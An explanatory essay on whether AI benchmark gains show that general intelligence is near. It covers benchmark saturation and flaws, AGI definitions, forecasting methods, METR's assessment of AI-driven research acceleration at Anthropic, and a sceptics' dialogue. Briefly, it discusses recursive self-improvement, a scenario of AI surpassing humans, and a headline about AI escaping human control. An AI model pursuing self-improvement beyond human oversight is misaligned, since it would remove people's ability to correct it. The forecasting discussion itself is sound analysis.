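# Whether benchmark progress in AI shows that autonomous general intelligence is near

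## What benchmarks measure and what "close to general intelligence" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether anyone is close to building one, and much of the disagreement is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In the last few years, the best systems have passed tests much sooner than the tests' makers expected, often within a year or so. Some researchers and company leaders take this as a sign that a machine able to think, learn and act on its own is near. Others say the tests measure only part of what such a machine would need, and many of them think it would be better to compare AI systems with animals, small children or the human brain.

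### How a benchmark works

FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good example. Its top level, Tier 4, dates from 2025. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) gives a first-hand account of how thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley to write problems that a professional might give to a collaborator or a very gifted graduate student. Each answer had to be a single exact number of about twenty digits or more. Such a number is too long to guess, and a computer can grade it without anyone reading a proof.

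In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model gets a problem, a tool for running Python code and a budget of one million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). It submits one answer per problem, and its score is the share of problems it gets right. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Both the harness and the token budget affect the score. Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

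A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Contamination is the presence of its questions or answers in a system's training data. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, think both real improvement and contamination drive saturation. One check for contamination is to compare a system's scores on problems its developer could have seen and problems it could not. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. With so few problems the gap could be due to chance, but contamination would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI had.

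Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A difficult test can still have low construct validity. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) criticizes hard mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, because a model can reach the right answer from memory or by a shortcut instead of by sound reasoning.

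A system's performance on a test is distinct from its competence, or underlying ability. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. After a first look, Epoch AI thinks the model found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the right paper is a real skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

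### Three tests and their flaws

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved 3 of the 48 problems (6.25%), according to the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI described some of the problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In May 2026, a system of AI agents for mathematicians reached 48% with no limit on computation, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Traders on another Manifold market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, had at one point put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at 4%. In September, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI claimed 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

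Part of that last jump came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more, so someone who solved every problem correctly might have scored only a little over 60% on the old set. The earlier models were therefore somewhat better than their scores suggest, and the improvement between May and September was smaller than it looks. The near-perfect score on the repaired set is still valid.

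Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many academic subjects, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that every model they tested at launch scored below 10%. They had filtered out questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low scores. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and newer models have since scored higher. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 and estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answer to about 29% of them.

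SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, a system must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI, which released this human-checked set in August 2024, reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o. Fifteen months later, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole set. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected a model's exposure to the projects during training. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, and nobody knows the size of either effect well enough to correct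 for it.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the best score on each, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and asked whether the gap exceeds what noise would produce on a test of $n$ items:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

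The saturation index $S$ runs from 0 to 1. On a 400-item test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%, the gap of 0.05 is roughly half the noise term of about 0.104, which gives an $S$ of 0.79. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or more.

The "29 of 60" figure counts tests that no longer rank the leading models, which is a larger group than the tests those models have mastered. The formula gives the same 0.79 for scores of 15% and 10% as for 90% and 85%, although a best score of 15% means that every model fails most of the test. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for a cluster of models well below the ceiling, but they admit that it is hard to tell apart from saturation in practice.

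They also looked for features that keep a benchmark from saturating. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five. This trend is modest and not statistically significant on its own, but age remained a predictor in a joint model. Larger tests saturated less, partly because the formula includes $n$. Keeping test questions secret made no visible difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Expert-written tests seemed less saturated than other tests of a similar age.

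When many models score near the maximum on a test, the test is saturated. If it is valid and covers its subject, saturation shows that those models have the ability it was designed to measure.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires both job performance and autonomy, which is the capacity to pursue a goal over a long period, gathering information and correcting errors without human help. A system that does every part of a job very well would not qualify if a person had to check the parts and combine them. The wording also matters commercially. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run until OpenAI declares AGI, and that an expert panel must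 now verify any such declaration.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, borrows most of OpenAI's definition but leaves out autonomy. It counts measurable task performance rather than the independent pursuit of goals, so a system could meet its definition years before it met OpenAI's.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, which runs from "emerging" (about an unskilled person) through "competent" (the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman". The other axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The paper classes the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are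 claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. *Levels of AGI* rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose how much control to hand over.

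In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet rejects skill as the measure of intelligence because a developer can produce skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. The ARC-AGI tests grew out of this idea. On this view, a high score means little until one knows how much training data and built-in knowledge the system needed to achieve it. An autonomous system must also find its own experience, a requirement that Chollet's definition leaves open. It has to decide what to try and notice when it has failed, without anyone supplying examples.

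The wording of a forecasting question can shift the answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

### From a score to a date

Anyone who infers from benchmark results that AGI is near is reasoning from the score to the ability tested, then to general ability, then to how far away AGI is, and finally to how long it will take to get there. Each of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

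The score may be wrong, as the faulty answer keys above show. It may also depend on how the test was run. The system that scored 48% on Tier 4 had no limit on computation, whereas Epoch AI's usual runs stop at a million tokens.

The test may measure less than people think. He takes scores of around 90% on Tier 4 to mean that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics nine times out of ten. That's a big inference from problems with known, numerical answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved conjectures from the lists of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 per problem and a computer to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98% on Tier 4, scored 3%. Bloom had chosen these unsolved conjectures for their difficulty and interest, so the 3% doesn't measure ability at ordinary research either. That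 ability lies somewhere between what the two tests measure, but the scores don't show where.

Scores on different benchmarks rise together, even across unrelated subjects, and this is the best reason to suspect that they reflect a general ability. But Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also offers a more mundane explanation, which is that AI companies may simply work on every domain before each release, for instance by buying training data for each. Either explanation would account for the correlation, but only a general ability would be expected to raise scores in domains that nobody has worked on.

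A benchmark can reveal gaps only in the abilities it tests, so it is hard to tell from any score how far AI systems remain from general intelligence. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the standard design: text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours, with experts still outperforming AI. Systems have now saturated most benchmarks of this kind, but they still struggle with some other tasks. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked in which step of the manual each part first appears, top models scored about 40%. When Epoch AI had models play a long board game repeatedly, they improved little or not at all. Nobody has a complete list of such gaps, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how large they are.

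Recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would progress on benchmarks, and the 4% on Manifold is a fair example. This should worry anyone who relies on AGI being decades away. But those forecasters had test scores to extrapolate from. No one has measured the remaining gap to general intelligence, so there is no trend from which to predict when it will close.

A person who is 80% confident in each of the five links, and who treats them as independent, should be about 33% confident in the whole chain (0.8^5). AGI could still be near for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

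### How far a score should move an opinion

An observation is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{near} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{far} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{near})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{far})}$$

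Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that AGI is near, meaning that a system will meet one of the definitions above by a given date. A model then gets a spectacular score, which this person would expect 90% of the time if AGI is near and 60% of the time if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds go from even to 3 to 2, and the probability rises from 50% to only 60%.

This person would have learned more from a failure. The chance of no such score is 10% if AGI is near and 40% if it is far, a ratio of one quarter, so a failure would have lowered a 50% probability that AGI is near to 20%.

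Benchmark scores rise together, so a tenth high score from the same model is largely predictable from the first nine and adds little evidence. Ten scores with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a probability from 50% to about 98% only if they were independent.

People disagree most about the 60%, the chance of seeing such scores even if AGI is far away. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Those who think heavy investment in testable skills would produce this record anyway will set the figure at 60% or higher. Someone who thinks only a broad and growing general ability could have produced it might say 10%, and would then go from even odds that AGI is near to 90% after seeing the same score.

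## The case that benchmark gains show general intelligence is near

Some people think today's benchmark scores would be very surprising if artificial general intelligence were still decades away. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". His co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability.

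They point to scores rising together on many different tests, and to the work AI systems already do inside the companies that build them.

### Breadth

Language models have improved at many tasks at once, whereas a chess program that gets better at chess improves at nothing else. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl list the gains of leading systems during 2025. Scores rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Different groups wrote these tests for different purposes. Over roughly the same period, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. These gains came largely without bigger training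 runs.

The simplest explanation for gains across many tests is that the models have acquired a general ability that each test measures differently. Contamination could also raise scores on many tests at once, so the best evidence comes from tests that were written after a model finished training or kept from its developer. GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI didn't have than on those it did, which is mild evidence against contamination.

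The timing of the gains also suggests that one change in method raised results on a wide range of tests. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024. The nonprofit METR separately measures how long a task AI can complete, and growth in that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

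The evidence is weaker for tasks that nobody trained for, which are a better test of general ability. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability, it found strong evidence in three: its own index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The exception was WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems and which recent training has probably not targeted. Models can improve on WeirdML without their progress speeding up, and a single benchmark isn't conclusive. But if reasoning training had produced a general gain, one would hope to see it on WeirdML.

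Bengio and colleagues also note that the most striking results come in domains where answers are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning needs a score to learn from, so it should work best in these domains. The breadth argument therefore makes a good case that AI systems can solve a broad range of problems with checkable answers, but a further argument is needed to show that this ability extends to the rest of what people do.

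### Benchmarks plus gaps

At the end of 2024, Lifland proposed a method he calls "benchmarks plus gaps" for estimating a date from a benchmark. The forecaster starts with a hard benchmark that resembles real work, then identifies what a system that passed it would still be unable to do.

His endpoint is a system that speeds up progress on AI algorithms to about five times what it would be without any AI built after 2024, rather than AGI itself. He thinks this requires AI that can do all of the research engineering, which means implementing and monitoring experiments. The AI would also need to match the median researcher at a leading AI company in "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running.

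The benchmark he chose was RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and he gave roughly even odds that AI would saturate it by the end of 2025. He then listed the most important gaps between RE-Bench and the endpoint: longer tasks, tasks with poorer feedback, large codebases, and the need to be much cheaper or faster than people. He left room for gaps he hadn't thought of. The forecast date is the date of saturation plus the time needed to close each gap:

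$$T = T_{\text{benchmark}} + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n$$

The gap for longer tasks is the easiest to estimate because it has a trend. If a system can handle tasks of length $h$, the endpoint requires length $H$, and the manageable length doubles every $d$ months, then

$$g_1 = d \times \log_2(H/h)$$

If RE-Bench corresponds to 8-hour tasks and real research engineering to projects of 256 hours, or about six weeks of work, the gap between them is five doublings. The figures that Bengio and colleagues give for 2025 imply a doubling time of a little over four months. With four months as the central guess, the gap is 20 months. The other numbers in this table, including the ranges, are invented for illustration. All of them are in months, counted from the end of 2025.

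| Gap | Short | Central | Long | Forecast if only this gap is long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 10 | 20 | 35 | March 2030 |
| Poor feedback | 2 | 6 | 48 | June 2032 |
| Large codebases | 1 | 3 | 6 | March 2029 |
| Cost and speed | 1 | 3 | 8 | May 2029 |
| Gaps not on the list | 0 | 4 | 36 | August 2031 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 133 | |

The central guesses for the gaps add up to 36 months, which puts the endpoint at the end of 2028. Lifland found it quite plausible that AI would reach it by then, and didn't think a much earlier date was crazy. The date ranges from February 2027 if every gap is short to January 2037 if every gap is long.

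Longer tasks account for 20 of the 36 months in the central estimate, but poor feedback adds more uncertainty. Using the long guess instead of the central one delays the forecast by 15 months for longer tasks and by 42 for poor feedback. The range for poor feedback is so wide because there is little evidence to base it on. A programming test returns a result in minutes, but it can take months to learn whether a research direction is worth pursuing, and even then good researchers may disagree. No one has a trend line for how fast AI is improving at work with such poor feedback.

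Simply adding the gaps may also be wrong, because it assumes that AI closes them one after another. If companies work on all five at once, the date depends on the slowest gap, and would be August 2027 using the central guesses. But a gap can't take less than zero months and can take many years, so the sum of the central guesses is probably too low as a central guess for the total. Lifland would also adjust the estimate for the growth of computing power and for help from AI along the way. If AI doubled the pace of progress from the start, 36 months would shrink to 18.

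The argument depends on the gaps closing at roughly the pace of the benchmarks, and there is good reason to doubt that they will. Once researchers can measure an ability well, they turn it into a benchmark and developers can train for it. The remaining gaps are abilities that researchers can't measure well, so progress on them should be slower on average. RE-Bench also consists of fairly straightforward engineering and doesn't require inventing a new approach to AI. If AGI requires a new approach, the list of gaps omits the largest one. Some defenders reply that the published literature contains many promising ideas that nobody has tried at scale, and that automated engineers could work through them even with mediocre taste. That could be right, but it is a conjecture about research, and benchmark results provide little evidence for or against it.

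The method does improve on most arguments about AGI by making people write down what they think is missing. Someone who thinks AGI is far away can enter 200 months in the row for the gap they believe remains, and others can then watch whether that gap closes.

### Feedback

Both arguments so far extend existing trends. If AI does a growing share of AI research, those trends could get steeper, because each model would help build the next one sooner. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. It adds that full recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable.

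Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the best outside evidence comes from METR. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main number comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

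METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate as about 80%, though this is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration.

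According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not settle how much of the gain came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration partly reflects the company catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

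These findings conflict less than they appear to, because training compute is only one input. A company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, or on running its own models for its researchers. One analysis counts that last expense as an input, while the other counts it as help from AI. The distinction matters mainly for predicting future progress. If Anthropic bought most of its acceleration, it has to keep increasing its spending to keep accelerating, whereas if the acceleration came from AI research assistance, better assistants could produce more of it.

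Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its judgement is valuable here, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

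The 1.9 is also hard to interpret, even if it is accurate. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. A deeper problem is that the size of a point on the scale depends on modelling assumptions. *General capability* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A model that gains points twice as fast is passing harder tests sooner, but its intelligence isn't necessarily growing twice as fast.

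#### From faster researchers to faster research

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, research wouldn't go 12 times faster, because it also needs computing power for experiments. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled.

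A standard formula from economics shows what that guess implies. Let $L$ be the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output, hold computing power fixed, and suppose that the pace of research is

$$R = L^{a}$$

For $R$ to equal 2 when $L$ is 3.5, $a$ must be about 0.55. With that value, a twelvefold increase in productivity would make research about four times as fast. METR estimates that the acceleration from all causes is about twofold. Either the staff overestimate how much help they get, or something else is slowing research more than the formula allows.

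Computing power is the obvious potential bottleneck. If researchers already have more ideas than they have the computing power to test, a million more automated researchers would mostly be waiting to run experiments. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers this the best objection to the idea that AI could improve itself explosively through software alone. He still thinks there is a good chance that computing power won't slow the process until its late stages. He argues that labour can probably replace other inputs more easily in AI research than economists have estimated it can in other fields. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during its investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

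Some of the work is also hard to automate for more ordinary reasons. An AI system may soon write all of a lab's code but still be unable to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, an example from Hindustan Times.

#### When acceleration sustains itself

A doubling of speed is a large effect, but it isn't yet the runaway process people call an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models the difference, which depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

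In a simplified version with one loop, suppose that 10% better AI raises research output by 5%, and that 10% more research output makes AI 8% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product $r$ is 0.4. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on. The total is

$$10\% \times (1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{10\%}{1 - r} \approx 17\%$$

Feedback has made the improvement two-thirds bigger and then died out. If $r$ were 1 or more, each round would be at least as large as the one before, and progress would keep accelerating without further push from outside. Wu roughly calculates from existing data that the loops aren't currently strong enough for this, though they seem to be getting stronger.

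The strongest form of the feedback argument depends on this premise, and METR's result doesn't establish it. A company could go twice as fast even with $r$ well below 1. Wu also separates narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI might keep improving at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. The feedback loop would then speed up without bringing AGI, on most definitions, any closer.

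Still, the evidence now gives more support to people who expected feedback to matter. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes that possibility seriously, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anyone who thought feedback would play a negligible role should probably change their mind.

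### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* combines all of this in one story with dates attached, so people can check it against events. Two recent assessments disagree sharply.

Zvi thinks reality is ahead of the scenario. He says the roughly twofold speedup METR found came several months earlier than in the scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The speedup is an uncertain estimate for one company and concerns well-specified tasks.

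Naam thinks real AI progress is far behind the scenario. On the scenario's scale, AI systems should by now be completing software tasks that take people months. He compared this with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where systems reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, and concluded that the scenario overestimates real-world task lengths by more than a hundredfold. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors were using METR's benchmark scale and warned that real work would look different. They have also updated their forecasts since. An expert in the relevant codebase may need only a tenth of the time listed on METR's scale, but that explains only part of the gap Naam found.

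Both assessments could be right about what they measure. Anthropic's researchers can make much faster progress with an assistant that does short tasks very well, even if they have to choose the tasks and check the results. Staff told METR that the acceleration has come mainly from this kind of assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on those autonomous contributions, because as long as people have to direct and check the work, their time limits how fast the loop can run.

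## The case that scores overstate how close it is

Lifland's forecast includes an entry for gaps that nobody has listed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about existential risk from AI, thinks such gaps make up most of the distance to AGI and that impressive performance hides this. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and puts the median date around 2075, though he calls these rough guesses. He defines AGI as a system that works out how to work things out, as humanity did, and can remake the world with what it learns, which is a higher bar than doing most jobs as well as people do.

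### The broken inference

When someone talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can infer a good deal about what else she can do. She will probably recognise a familiar structure in a new setting. If she adds or removes a property of a mathematical object, she will have a sense of which facts still hold. Oral exams depend on this inference, because an hour of questions can cover only a fraction of what a student should be able to do.

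Benson-Tilsen thinks high scores don't show understanding in a language model as they would in a student, because of how developers train models. Training favours tasks that are short, easy to score clearly, and well covered by examples of good performance in the data. A student can't read millions of examples, so she has to understand the subject to do well, whereas a model can get much further on examples alone. The best signs of understanding tend to appear in work that takes a long time, is hard to score and leaves few examples, so training selects for them only weakly. He thinks a model's concepts come mostly from its data, and that it can recombine them but can't reshape them to fit a new context as people do.

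Benchmarks have much the same bias. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen points out that benchmark tasks are generally short, give clear feedback and resemble one another. They therefore mostly test models on the kinds of tasks that training has focused on most.

More recent evidence supports only part of this account. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems do very well on huge software projects, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs little new thinking. It predicts that by the end of 2026 they will complete half of such projects, even when a person would need years or decades. Ease of scoring still seems to matter a great deal, but length matters less than Benson-Tilsen thought. He could reply that a long project with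 a test at every step is a series of short tasks. That may be right, but it means many jobs that take people years are within reach.

### The missing update

When a system does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people become more confident that the system has it. Benson-Tilsen agrees that they should, but says they should also become less confident that the task required general intelligence. He thinks many people leave out this second step, which he calls the missing update.

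An invented example shows how much difference it makes. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent, and is 80% sure that only a generally intelligent system could pass a certain test. A generally intelligent system would pass 90% of the time. If the test doesn't require general intelligence after all, other systems would also pass 90% of the time. The system passes. Writing $G$ for "the system is generally intelligent",

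$$P(G \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 36\%$$

The same pass lowers the probability that the test requires general intelligence from 80% to 29%.

Now the system passes another test, which requires general intelligence only if the first one did. Someone who made both updates should still put the chance that the system is generally intelligent at 36%, because it was equally likely to pass this test either way. Someone who is still 80% sure that such tests require general intelligence will raise that chance to 74% and will be nearly certain after a few more passes, even though only the first pass was evidence.

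A sceptic can use the missing update to explain away any success, unless they need independent evidence that the system lacks something that people who pass the test have. Demski provided some from his own use of language models. He found them faultless as an interactive textbook on category theory, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove. These observations are from 2025 or earlier, and he hadn't yet repeated the category theory conversations with reasoning models. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so this evidence is now weaker.

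### Where Benson-Tilsen and Demski stop agreeing

Demski began the dialogue thinking there was about a 50% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself to superhuman levels by around 2030. He and Benson-Tilsen agreed that current models did poorly on truly new tasks and needed far more data than people do. They also agreed that a person who knew everything the models know could do a great deal that the models can't.

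Demski first argued that models had improved from roughly elementary-school writing in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn mostly from what humans have written, which makes the human level a natural place to stop. Demski accepted this and offered a better argument based on training methods. Imitating text limits a model to about the level of the people who wrote it. Training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises it to whatever people can test, which includes performance far above their own.

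They also disagreed about whether models are creative at all. Demski cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and could sometimes write the code for it. Benson-Tilsen thought the model was only attaching a new label to concepts it already had. He said children form the concept of a chair largely on their own and learn the word afterwards. Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do.

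He also argued that AI might not need much creativity to cause an explosion in capabilities. A professor's vision for a new kind of AI can take several generations of graduate students 30 years to implement. If AI reduced that to a few weeks, people could try every neglected idea in the field. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would do much more than double the pace of the research that matters. He thinks AGI needs the kind of idea that most researchers never have and even a genius has only a few times.

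The disagreement thus depends on how many ideas are missing and how fast they arrive. Benson-Tilsen suggests starting from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. If $k$ ideas are missing and they arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of having them all within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^j}{j!}$$

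He doesn't put numbers into the formula. The table shows the chance of finding all the missing ideas within five years if researchers without AI help would find one per decade, a rate chosen purely for illustration.

| Missing ideas | No help from AI | Research twice as fast | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 56% |

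Benson-Tilsen puts the chance that the labs' current work leads to AGI by 2030 below 4%. At these rates, a figure that low makes sense only if several ideas are almost certainly missing. But he admits he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. If there were a 25% chance that only one idea is missing, that alone would add about 10 percentage points to the probability of AGI by 2030, even with no help from AI. To justify his estimate, he would therefore have to assume a slower rate of discovery or be more confident about the number of missing ideas than he claims to be.

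Demski thought the disagreement depended on whether the important parts of intelligence are present in the data developers will soon have, in a form their training methods can find. Benson-Tilsen doubts that they are, because people rarely write down how they think. A published proof, for example, leaves out the false starts and half-formed ideas its author dropped. Demski expects models to pick up enough of this thinking with more of the same methods. Reinforcement learning supports his view for problems with checkable answers, because the model makes its own false starts and can learn from them.

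Neither persuaded the other on this point, though Demski ended at about 30%. Benson-Tilsen was still asking for evidence that current models are even slightly creative, and for a reason to expect their creativity to improve within a few years.

### Weak agency

One commenter on the dialogue agreed that confidence in an early AGI was misplaced but thought Benson-Tilsen had missed the best reason. Models in mid-2025 clearly lacked agency, the ability to get things done over many steps, whereas it is hard to say what counts as creativity. Anthropic's Claude had made terrible decisions running a vending machine business, and the commenter knew of no language model that had finished a Pokémon game with a fixed harness. The commenter suspected that serious research also depends on agency, since a researcher who works alone for a long time must avoid being taken in by her own bad ideas.

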